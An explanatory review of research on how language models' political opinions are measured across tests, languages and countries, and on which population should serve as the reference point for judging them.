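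The second test used 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Before each vote, Swiss citizens receive an official booklet about the proposals. Barmettler gave nine leading models the booklet's summary and told them to answer only yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of the time in German, which left eight models for the main comparison.

| | Questionnaire | Referendums |
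|---|---|---|
| Items | 67 policy questions | 48 real proposals |
| Possible answers | Four | Two |
| Text in the prompt | Question with arguments for and against | Summary from the booklet |
| Compared with | Politicians' own answers | Parties' official voting recommendations |
| Average correlation between party position and agreement | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| Social Democrats or Centre | Social Democrats ahead by 4 points | Centre ahead by 22 points |

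(The last two rows cover the eight models that took both tests.)

The correlation is Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings. With six parties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / 210

where d is the difference between a party's place from left to right and its place from lowest to highest agreement. If agreement falls with every step to the right, ρ is −1. A model that agrees most with the Centre, then with the Green Liberals, Liberals, Greens, Social Democrats and People's Party has a ρ of −0.03. If the order is Centre, Liberals, Green Liberals, People's Party, Greens and Social Democrats, ρ is 0.6. An average of +0.34 is therefore what one would expect from models that agree most with the centre or centre-right, and it doesn't make them right-wing. Five of the eight models agreed most with the Centre, while Claude agreed most with the Green Liberals on both tests.

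ρ was higher on the referendums than on the questionnaire for every one of the eight models. If each model were equally likely to move either way, the chance of all eight moving in the same direction would be 2 × 0.5⁸, or about 0.008. That is the p-value that Barmettler reports, and the lowest that eight models can produce with this test. None of the individual correlations on the referendums was statistically significant.

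### Why the Swiss result changed

The obvious suspect is the switch from four answers to two. On the questionnaire, agreement for one question is

agreement = 100 × (1 − (model's answer − party's answer)² / 100²)

If a model answers "rather yes" on the four-option questionnaire and a party answers "rather no", they still agree 75%. The same mild disagreement scores zero in a referendum, so agreement should fall with every party. But it fell very unevenly, by 37 points for the Social Democrats and 6 for the Liberals. The questionnaire's formula also slightly favours centrist parties, because their members give more moderate answers, yet the models' agreement with the left was highest on that test. The number of options is therefore unlikely to explain the whole reversal. Barmettler published the data, so anyone can check this by reducing the questionnaire answers to yes or no.

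Barmettler prefers another explanation, that models support progressive principles but become cautious when they see a specific bill. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects most proposals will agree with them less often without becoming more conservative. This fits Grok and Mistral well, which voted yes on only 3 and 8 of the 48 proposals. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive answer and 94% of those where it was the conservative one. But the other six models voted yes about as often as no, so a general dislike of change can't explain their results.

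Memory is a more serious possibility. GPT-5.4 matched the majority of Swiss voters on 47 of the 48 proposals, and the results may have been in its training data. A model that repeats the results will agree most with whichever party wins most often, and in Switzerland's consensus system that is likely to be a party near the centre. Because GPT-5.4 matched all but one result, its agreement with each party must be within a few points of that party's success rate. Barmettler argues that remembering results wouldn't explain the move to the centre, because the results don't determine which party a model agrees with, but they do largely determine it for a model that matches nearly all of them. Six models did not match the results significantly less often on votes held after their release than on earlier ones. However, two of these models, Command A and Llama, had only eight later votes each, too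 few to rule out a sizeable effect.

The study also has a single author, an independent researcher, and no other team has repeated it in another country with referendums. It is good evidence that a left-of-centre score on a questionnaire doesn't predict how a model will vote on actual bills, but weaker evidence that models are centrist, because the switch to real votes also changed the subjects, the answer options, the text in the prompt and the form of the parties' positions.

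### The Political Compass in 300 versions

Small changes to a single test can also move a model's score. In the Washington Post's test, removing the word limit sharply reduced the share of one-sided answers. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, did the most thorough check of this kind on the Political Compass. They tested eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, running 300 versions of the test on each model at each of three levels of numerical precision. The versions varied the language, the instructions, the order of the answer options and the symbols that marked them, among other things.

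The test's makers don't publish its scoring, so the researchers worked out the weights by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. Of the 62 propositions, 18 affect the economic score, 43 the social score and one neither. Changing an economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 for a social answer, so a few economic answers can change a model's label.

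A model that always picks the first option, whatever the proposition, would score 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis. Language models tend to favour certain positions in a list, so this habit can look like a political view in a study that uses only one order. Debevc and colleagues reversed the order of the options in half of their versions, so the errors cancel out.

Averaging can mislead in a different way, because random answers average to zero. The smallest Gemma model scored close to the centre, but only 50% of its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction, the share expected from guessing. The share for the largest Gemma model was about 70%. A reader who saw only the final scores might call the small model a centrist, when its answers hardly depended on the questions.

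The larger models still leaned towards the left-libertarian corner on average across all the versions, so the direction of the lean doesn't depend on one prompt. Barmettler also cites a study of 26 models by Sakhawat and colleagues, in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and the phrasing less than 2%. Rankings of models may therefore be fairly reliable even when their exact positions aren't.

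Some changes to a test, however, go beyond rephrasing its questions. When Debevc and colleagues told models to accept each proposition's premise "without applying a safety filter" and let them write an answer first, social scores moved between 0.6 and 3.1 points towards the authoritarian end.

Averaging over 300 versions gives a better estimate of a model's score, but as Debevc and colleagues note, the test's zero point may still not match any country's average. To compare the models with Poles, Americans and Nigerians, researchers would have to give the test to a representative sample of each population.

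### The same question in another language

People in different countries mostly use chatbots in their own languages. If a model's answers changed with the language, it could in principle be moderate by local standards everywhere.

The official booklets for Swiss referendums exist in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the proposals and Claude on 94%, but Llama 4 Maverick on only 58% and Mistral Large on 50%. Llama answered yes 54% of the time in French and 94% in Italian. Mistral answered yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. The proposals and the parties' recommendations were the same in every language, so the models' answers changed while the yardstick stayed the same, the reverse of the example from Durmus and colleagues.

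French-speaking and German-speaking cantons often vote differently, but the differences between the models' French and German answers didn't follow the same pattern. With only 48 votes, the test had little more than a 50% chance of detecting a moderate link between the two.

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, used 239 statements from European voting advice applications in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Of 15 models, they kept the six whose answers stayed consistent when the wording changed. On the overall left-right measure, answers in the other four languages did not differ significantly from answers in English. Support for environmental protection was somewhat stronger in German, Spanish and Italian.

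Similar answers in five languages could mean that a model has one set of opinions, or five sets that happen to agree. To find out, Weeber and colleagues trained two small models to take more left-wing or more right-wing positions, using statements from English-language party manifestos. Although the training was only in English, the models' answers shifted by almost the same amount in all five languages. This is good evidence that the models share opinions between Western languages, but it comes from fairly small, older models and from languages with plenty of training text.

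*Bias Beyond Borders* reports much larger differences. It gives a DeepSeek model's average position on the Political Compass propositions in 32 languages, on a scale from −10 (left or libertarian) to +10 (right or authoritarian). The averages run from −2.49 in Portuguese to +2.62 in Zulu. In 18 languages, the margin of error includes zero. In the other 14, the average is on the left in eight, including English and Arabic, and on the right in six (Amharic, Northern Sotho, Thai, Tsonga, Xhosa and Zulu).

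The model's more conservative scores in African languages have simpler possible explanations than values learned from those languages. These languages have little text online, and poor comprehension of a question may lead a model to answer "agree" more often, which would change its score without any difference in values. The Spanish average is −0.03, almost 2.5 points from the Portuguese one, although the two languages are closely related and both have a lot of training text. Noise or differences in translation could produce a gap like that.

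Debevc and colleagues averaged over many versions of the test in each of 14 languages and found that changing the language typically moved a score by only 0.5 to 0.8 points, roughly the effect of reversing one or two of the 62 answers. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian moved scores about as much as French and German did, so the size of the effect didn't simply depend on how much text a language has. The researchers conclude that the models use one political outlook in all the languages, with some drift, and don't adapt to each culture.

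On moral and policy questions, translating the test doesn't make a capable model adopt the average views of the language's speakers. Haslett and colleagues found much the same when they put WVS questions to American and Chinese models in Chinese. If such a model looks ordinary in Sweden and radical in Nigeria, that is mainly because Swedes and Nigerians hold different views. For weaker models, and for languages with little training text, researchers should check the answers themselves before drawing that conclusion.

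Refusals can vary with the language too. Barmettler cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but 19% of those asked in English.

### Questions about governments

Language has a stronger effect when the question is about a particular country's government. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, collected 60 issues from American and Chinese news, half about each country. Four models each wrote 36,000 texts on these issues in English and Chinese, including letters, reports and stories. Another model then classified each text as in favour, against or neutral. The table gives the percentage of texts in favour minus the percentage against.

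| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen 3 | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

On Chinese issues, every model was much more favourable in Chinese, including the two American ones. On American issues, the Chinese models became more critical in Chinese, but the American models didn't. These figures are only a rough guide to sympathy for either country, because a text counts as "in favour" if it supports the issue itself, and one of the American issues was China and Russia strengthening ties against the United States.

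Buyl and colleagues warned that a model's home region and its language are hard to separate, since a Russian company's model, for example, may have learned from more Russian text. Lim and Röttger could compare the two because they tested every model in both languages. Switching languages changed the distribution of views slightly more than switching from American to Chinese models (average divergence of 0.066 versus 0.056).

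In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues offer an explanation that applies beyond China. They selected 37 countries, including Vietnam, Hungary and Sweden, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. They asked GPT and Claude models 4,941 questions about these countries' politics, in English and in the local language, and had a model judge which answer was more favourable to the government. The less free a country's press, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable. In the countries with the freest press, the two languages gave similar results, or the local-language answer was slightly more critical.

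This pattern is only a correlation, so Waight and colleagues looked for the mechanism in China. About 1.6% of the Chinese documents in a large public training dataset shared long passages with news that the state had scripted or promoted, and the share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned certain leaders or institutions. They then trained an older Llama model further on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Training on ordinary Chinese web text had a smaller effect, so the language alone can't explain the shift.

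Human judges confirmed the result for China. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each came from, and chose the one from Chinese as more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. When the questions weren't about China, they chose that one about half the time. The companies don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't confirm that the same mechanism works in their models. The models in the paper are also out of date, but Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the researchers, reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

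Web search, as well as training data, may affect the opinions a chatbot expresses, because searches in different languages find different sources. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that 16.7% of AI systems' citations went to state-controlled media when the question was in a country's own language, compared with 6.0% when it was in English.

Telling a model where the user comes from has less effect. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested seven models on international conflicts and found that stating the user's nationality moved answers only slightly towards the user's country, with a significant net shift in just one model. A user's party matters far more, judging by Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment with self-declared Republicans.

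None of this makes a model consistently more left-wing or right-wing. An answer that favours the government supports the left in one country and the right in another, and it may support the other side after an election. Researchers who mix questions about the government with questions about policy could therefore mistake deference to whoever is in power for a political lean in the model's local-language answers. They can avoid this by scoring the two kinds of question separately.

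## Which population should be the yardstick

Most comparisons so far have used countries, because surveys and elections are national. But a devout farmer and a secular engineer in the same country may disagree more than two engineers in different countries. So before choosing a country's population as the yardstick, it helps to know how well a person's country predicts the distance between their opinions and a model's.

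### How much a country explains

Wightman and colleagues tested this with the European Social Survey. They compared ten models with 50,116 people in 30 countries and used 15 personal characteristics, including education, income, religion and occupation. Over the whole sample, their agreement score (1 for identical answers) averaged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. Because the models' levels differed so much, the researchers measured how far each group departed from each model's own average:

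deviation = average over the ten models of (group's agreement − whole sample's agreement)

Swedes were closest to the models and Bulgarians furthest, with a gap of 0.09. That is almost half a step on a five-option question, or one step on a scale from 0 to 10. No single personal characteristic produced as wide a gap.

| Groups compared | Gap in agreement |
|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 |
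| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

People with more education agreed more with the models, with a noticeable jump between a master's degree and a doctorate. Religious people agreed less than non-religious people. People on farms and in the countryside agreed more than people in big cities, so the models' closest matches weren't simply an urban elite.

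Swedes are also richer and less religious than Bulgarians on average, so the gap between the countries could come from the makeup of their populations. To check, Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents until their mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics resembled that of the whole survey. A devout Swede with little schooling, for example, counted for more than before. If the mix explained the differences between countries, reweighting should have removed most of them, but it reduced the spread of the country averages by only 1% to 15%, depending on the model. Some religious differences remained after the reweighting, so religion may explain a little more of the spread than these figures indicate.

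The researchers also tried to predict each person's agreement score. Country alone explained 7.3% of the variation between individuals for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. This was about as much as, or more than, all 15 personal characteristics explained together. Country and characteristics combined explained 28% to 43%, so most of the variation remained unexplained. A country's average therefore summarizes its people's distance from a model reasonably well but predicts any one person's distance poorly.

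### Personal values and practical questions

For most models, country explained less of the variation on the survey's 21 questions about basic personal values, such as the importance of being rich or loyal to friends, than on the full set of questions. The drop was especially large for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, where personal characteristics became more important by comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 was the clearest exception.

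The other questions cover topics such as European unification, trust in the United Nations and adoption by gay couples. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to practical questions like these partly reflect a country's political climate and media. A Swede and a Bulgarian may be equally loyal to their friends but have heard very different public debates about adoption. The psychologists Fischer and Schwartz also argued in 2011 that basic values vary much more within countries than between them.

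Neither set of questions is the correct one. People with the same abstract values can want opposite laws, and political labels mostly describe positions on laws. The choice of country therefore matters more for judging whether a model is progressive than for judging whether it shares someone's personal values.

Outside Europe, how well a person's country predicts their opinions varies widely. In Pew Research Center's *How people around the world view same-sex marriage*, which covers 32 places, 97% of Nigerian Christians and 98% of Nigerian Muslims oppose same-sex marriage, so knowing that someone is Nigerian is almost enough to predict their view. Opinion is more divided within Israel, where support is 4% among Haredi and other religious Jews but around three quarters among secular ones, and within Taiwan, where it is 75% among adults under 35 and about a third among older adults. More educated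 people were more supportive in 22 of the 32 places, and people with higher incomes were more supportive in ten.

Many people also don't regard their nation as the main part of their culture. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) asked 5,629 people in 13 countries to choose the three kinds of identity that matter most to their culture. The most common choices were religion or tradition (48%), family (39%) and nationality (36%). A Muslim in France might reasonably prefer to know how a model's opinions compare with those of other Muslims rather than those of the French population as a whole.

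### Describing a model and deciding what it should say

A researcher describing a model's opinions can compare them with those of several countries' populations. Choosing a yardstick is harder for a developer deciding how the model answers by default, because a user who asks a question gets one answer.

A model being to the left of a population doesn't by itself mean that the developer should move it, though people often draw that conclusion without an argument. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats human preferences as evidence about how a model should behave, but not as the final standard. A model designed to resist a common prejudice will not match the views of people who hold it.

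Four populations are plausible candidates for both jobs, and they have different strengths in each.

### Voters in the user's country

Someone in Warsaw who asks whether a chatbot is left-wing probably wants to know where its views would fall in Polish politics. The user's country is therefore the natural yardstick for describing a chatbot's politics.

There is also a good argument for letting a society's views influence a model's answers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about values. If developers built one moral doctrine into a powerful technology, they would impose it on everyone who rejects it. A model that followed principles a society had endorsed would largely avoid this.

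Developers already adapt models to individual countries to a limited extent. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes systems that reflect local laws, norms and values, and a pilot for students in Estonia. Localisation may change ChatGPT's language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts, and the company's human-rights limits apply everywhere. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its rulebook for model behaviour, makes an exception for compliance with local law. *PALMs* (2026) goes further by training a separate model for each of five populations (the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy), using about 92,000 to 193,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses for each.

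The main objection is that a majority can support oppression. Gabriel argues that governing a territory doesn't give anyone the right to decide how AI is used there, unless we accept a naive relativism. Pew found that 92% of Swedes and 2% of Nigerians favour same-sex marriage. A model that followed national majorities would support it in Sweden and oppose it in Nigeria, where homosexuality is illegal, even when the person asking was gay.

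A model also can't easily identify which country to follow. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* found that prompting in a language works better when only one country uses it. A Spanish prompt may produce the average opinion of Spanish-speaking countries instead of, say, Mexico's.

### Voters in the developer's country

The argument for using the developer's country as the yardstick is accountability. American voters can elect people who regulate OpenAI, while Brazilians have much less influence over the company. The US government has already set conditions for the models it buys. A single national yardstick is also easier to test against than a different one for every market.

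If the public in a developer's home country should set the yardstick, then Chinese opinion is the yardstick for DeepSeek, even for its users in Brazil or the United States. Americans who want ChatGPT to follow American opinion everywhere would probably object to that. If so, they have some other reason for preferring American opinion.

Using Americans as the yardstick would currently favour a supportive answer on same-sex marriage. Pew found 63% of Americans in favour in 2023, including 82% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans. In 2001, 35% were in favour and 57% opposed, according to Pew Research Center's *Key facts about same-sex marriage around the world* (2026). A model that followed the American majority would have reversed its answer between 2001 and 2023. Some people will see that as a merit because the model would have kept up with public opinion, while others will object that nothing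 about the couples had changed.

### Everyone who uses the model

Users receive the answers, wherever they live, and developers already train models on people's preferences between responses. If the aim is to serve the people who rely on a product, it seems odd to measure it against a public that includes many who never use it.

Using a model's own users as the yardstick is a problem because the model's opinions can affect who keeps using it. Suppose a model supports same-sex marriage, and 60 of its 100 users agree. If 20 of the 40 who disagree leave in annoyance, support among the remaining users rises from 60% to 75%. The model now looks more representative, although its answers are the same and it serves fewer people.

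People who never open a chatbot can still be affected by one, for example when an employer or a newspaper uses it. A developer would also have to decide whether to give more weight to someone who asks a hundred questions a day than to someone who asks one a month.

Even a complete survey of users might not produce a single set of preferences to follow. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preferences between model responses from people in several countries and found wide variation within each country. The models' own responses were mostly secular and favoured self-expression, although some became more traditional in Hindi.

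### Everyone in the world

Using the whole world's population gives a farmer in Indonesia and a programmer in California equal weight. Gabriel also offers a practical reason for using it, that AI may be as hard to divide into national versions as the internet has been. Some organisations are already collecting the opinions this yardstick would need. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues Challenge* describes a collection of views on AI from thousands of people in over 70 countries.

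Many "global averages" give every country equal weight, whatever its population. Ipsos' *Pride Report 2026* says that its 26-country average isn't adjusted for population and isn't meant as a total. Wightman and colleagues also chose not to weight countries by population, so the largest wouldn't dominate their results. Equal weighting suits a comparison of countries, but it can't show what most people think.

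A simplified example with three countries shows the difference.

| Country | Population | Favour same-sex marriage |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 10 million | 90% |
| Netherlands | 20 million | 90% |
| Indonesia | 280 million | 5% |

If each country counts once, average support for same-sex marriage is (90 + 90 + 5) / 3, or about 62%. If each person counts once, support is 13%, because 9 million Swedes, 18 million Dutch people and 14 million Indonesians are in favour, a total of 41 million out of 310 million. A model that supported same-sex marriage would be with the majority by the first method and in a small minority by the second.

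The average shifts less than this in real data. Equaldex's *Support of same-sex marriage* gives an unweighted average of 53.7% in favour and 42.2% opposed across all 32 places in Pew's survey. Pew's article gives the level of support for 23 of those places. The unweighted average for these 23 is 58%, and weighting by rough population figures lowers it to about 50%.

India accounts for about 41% of the people in those 23 places, and 53% of Indians are in favour. If Indian support were 20 points lower, the weighted average would fall by 8 points and the unweighted one by less than 1. Mainland China, with about 1.4 billion people, isn't in the survey, so neither figure measures world opinion.

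A study may also not have applied the weighting it describes, so this is worth checking. Van Liemt and colleagues report weighting their combined sample by national population, but their overall figure for religion or tradition, 48%, matches the result of pooling the respondents without weights. India has nearly half of the 13 countries' people, and 57% of Indian respondents chose this answer, so population weights would raise the total to about 54%.

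The deeper objection, raised in *Justice After Identity*, is that a moderate average can conceal several groups of people with incompatible values. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) suggests a more modest rule, under which an AI system should respect a society's ranking of two options only where people generally agree on it. Without that agreement, society's preferences don't determine what the system should do.

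### Same-sex marriage by each yardstick

The table applies these yardsticks to a model that supports same-sex marriage. The third column describes the model, and the last gives the answer a developer would choose by following the majority.

| Reference population | In favour | The supportive model compared with this population | Answer that follows the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's country: Sweden | 92% | Ordinary | Support |
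| User's country: South Korea | 41% | Fairly progressive | Oppose |
| User's country: Nigeria | 2% | Extremely progressive | Oppose |
| Developer's country: United States | 63% | Mildly progressive | Support |
| All users | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 23 places, counting countries | 58% | Mildly progressive | Support |
| 23 places, counting people | About 50% | In one of two equal camps | No clear answer |

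("Progressive" here means more socially liberal than the population's average.)

The percentages also depend on the survey. Support in Sweden is 92% in Pew's survey but 73% in Ipsos', and support in Spain is 87% in Pew's but 74% in Ipsos'. Pew interviewed Swedes and Spaniards by telephone, whereas Ipsos runs its surveys online. Differences in method or wording could explain part of the gap. The supportive model would look a little less typical in Sweden by Ipsos' figures.

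A poll on same-sex marriage also gives everyone's opinion the same weight, including people whose own marriages are not at issue. Gabriel points out that people have preferences about others' conduct, including their sexuality, and that automatically counting these preferences can restrict others' freedom. A developer could respond by giving more weight to gay people's preferences, but opponents who regard marriage as a shared institution would say they have a stake in its definition too. Choosing a different population would not settle this disagreement, because it is about which preferences should count.

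### Evidence and human rights

Some answers shouldn't depend on any population. For example, one of the European Social Survey's questions is whether natural processes or human activity cause climate change. A model that follows the scientific evidence will disagree with respondents who reject it, which will lower its agreement score. The score is useful for describing how far the model's answer is from theirs, but it is no reason to change the answer.

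Evidence can settle some questions in the dispute over same-sex marriage, such as how children of same-sex couples fare, but not whether marriage is a religious institution or whether the state should treat all couples alike.

Human rights offer a standard for questions of that kind. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) argues that countries are more likely to agree on basic rights than on human values in general, which differ both within and between countries. Gabriel notes that African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain justifications for human rights. People can accept the same right for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. A model built on such rights would impose less on its users than one built on a full moral theory.

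Critics answer that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights favours Western liberal values. Gabriel also argues that the rights with the broadest support protect people from harm but give little guidance about what else to do. Positive rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) calls respect for human rights necessary but not sufficient.

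The doctrine only partly settles the question of same-sex marriage. The Universal Declaration grants "men and women" the right to marry and doesn't mention same-sex couples. The European Court of Human Rights requires states to recognize these couples legally, but not to let them marry. Many people argue from equality that marriage should follow, but a developer who relied only on established international law would have a stronger basis for opposing the imprisonment of gay people than for supporting their right to marry.

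Gabriel also considers a thought experiment from Rawls, in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. People who didn't know whether they would be gay might well want the option of same-sex marriage. But they also wouldn't know whether they would belong to a religion that rejects it, so the result depends on how they weigh being unable to marry against living in a society that allows marriages their religion rejects.

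### Neutrality by degrees

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be completely neutral, which would mean that developers can't avoid choosing a yardstick by making a model neutral. The middle of the political spectrum is itself a position, and silence can help the stronger side. The ideal of neutrality also rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. Training data and the people who rate responses introduce biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still give slanted individual answers.

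According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), Rawls distinguished between neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects, and held that neutral effects are impossible. For example, a school that teaches every view fairly will still change which views its pupils hold.

Fisher and colleagues nevertheless think developers should try to get closer to neutrality. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it.

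| Technique | On same-sex marriage, the developer would | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Have the model decline to answer | Little use to the person asking |
| Avoidance | Have it give related facts only | Possible confusion or hidden slant |
| Reasonable pluralism | Have it present all reasonable views | Long answers, and a dispute over "reasonable" |
| Output transparency | Let it take a side and label the bias | The bias can still persuade |
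| Uniform neutrality | Give every user the same kind of answer | No adaptation to the user |
| Reflective neutrality | Match the answer to the user's own views | Less contact with opposing views |
| System transparency | Publish the model's overall leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Leave users to choose among models with different biases | Confusion, and unsafe models among the choices |

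Uniform neutrality requires a model to give a Swede and a Nigerian the same answer, while reflective neutrality allows it to give each an answer that reflects their own views. Both are reasonable meanings of "neutral", and choosing between them is close to choosing between one yardstick for everyone and one for each user.

The researchers then tested models on different kinds of question. On political opinions, GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers, while DeepSeek R1 took a side in 20.8%. For 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration, Fisher and colleagues decided that a model should answer directly, without balancing both sides. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. These percentages are approximate, because GPT-4o also classified the answers, and human annotators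 who checked a small sample agreed with it 75% of the time.

Whether a model should give a balanced answer about same-sex marriage depends on how its developer classifies the issue. If the developer treats it as a political opinion, the model should present both sides. If the developer treats it as a universal right, presenting both sides is a failure.

The balanced answer would not seem neutral to everyone either. It could sound conservative in Sweden, where 92% of people answer the question the same way, and radical in Nigeria, where 2% hold one of the views it would present as reasonable. There may still be good reasons for a model to give it, such as helping people understand those who disagree with them, but most people in both countries would oppose treating the question as open.

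Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label" that would break down a model's leanings by type, such as economic and social, and list possible sources of bias. Because biases differ between places, they want separate labels for different countries and languages. A Swedish label could list a model's support for same-sex marriage as ordinary, while a Nigerian label for the same model could list it as extremely rare.
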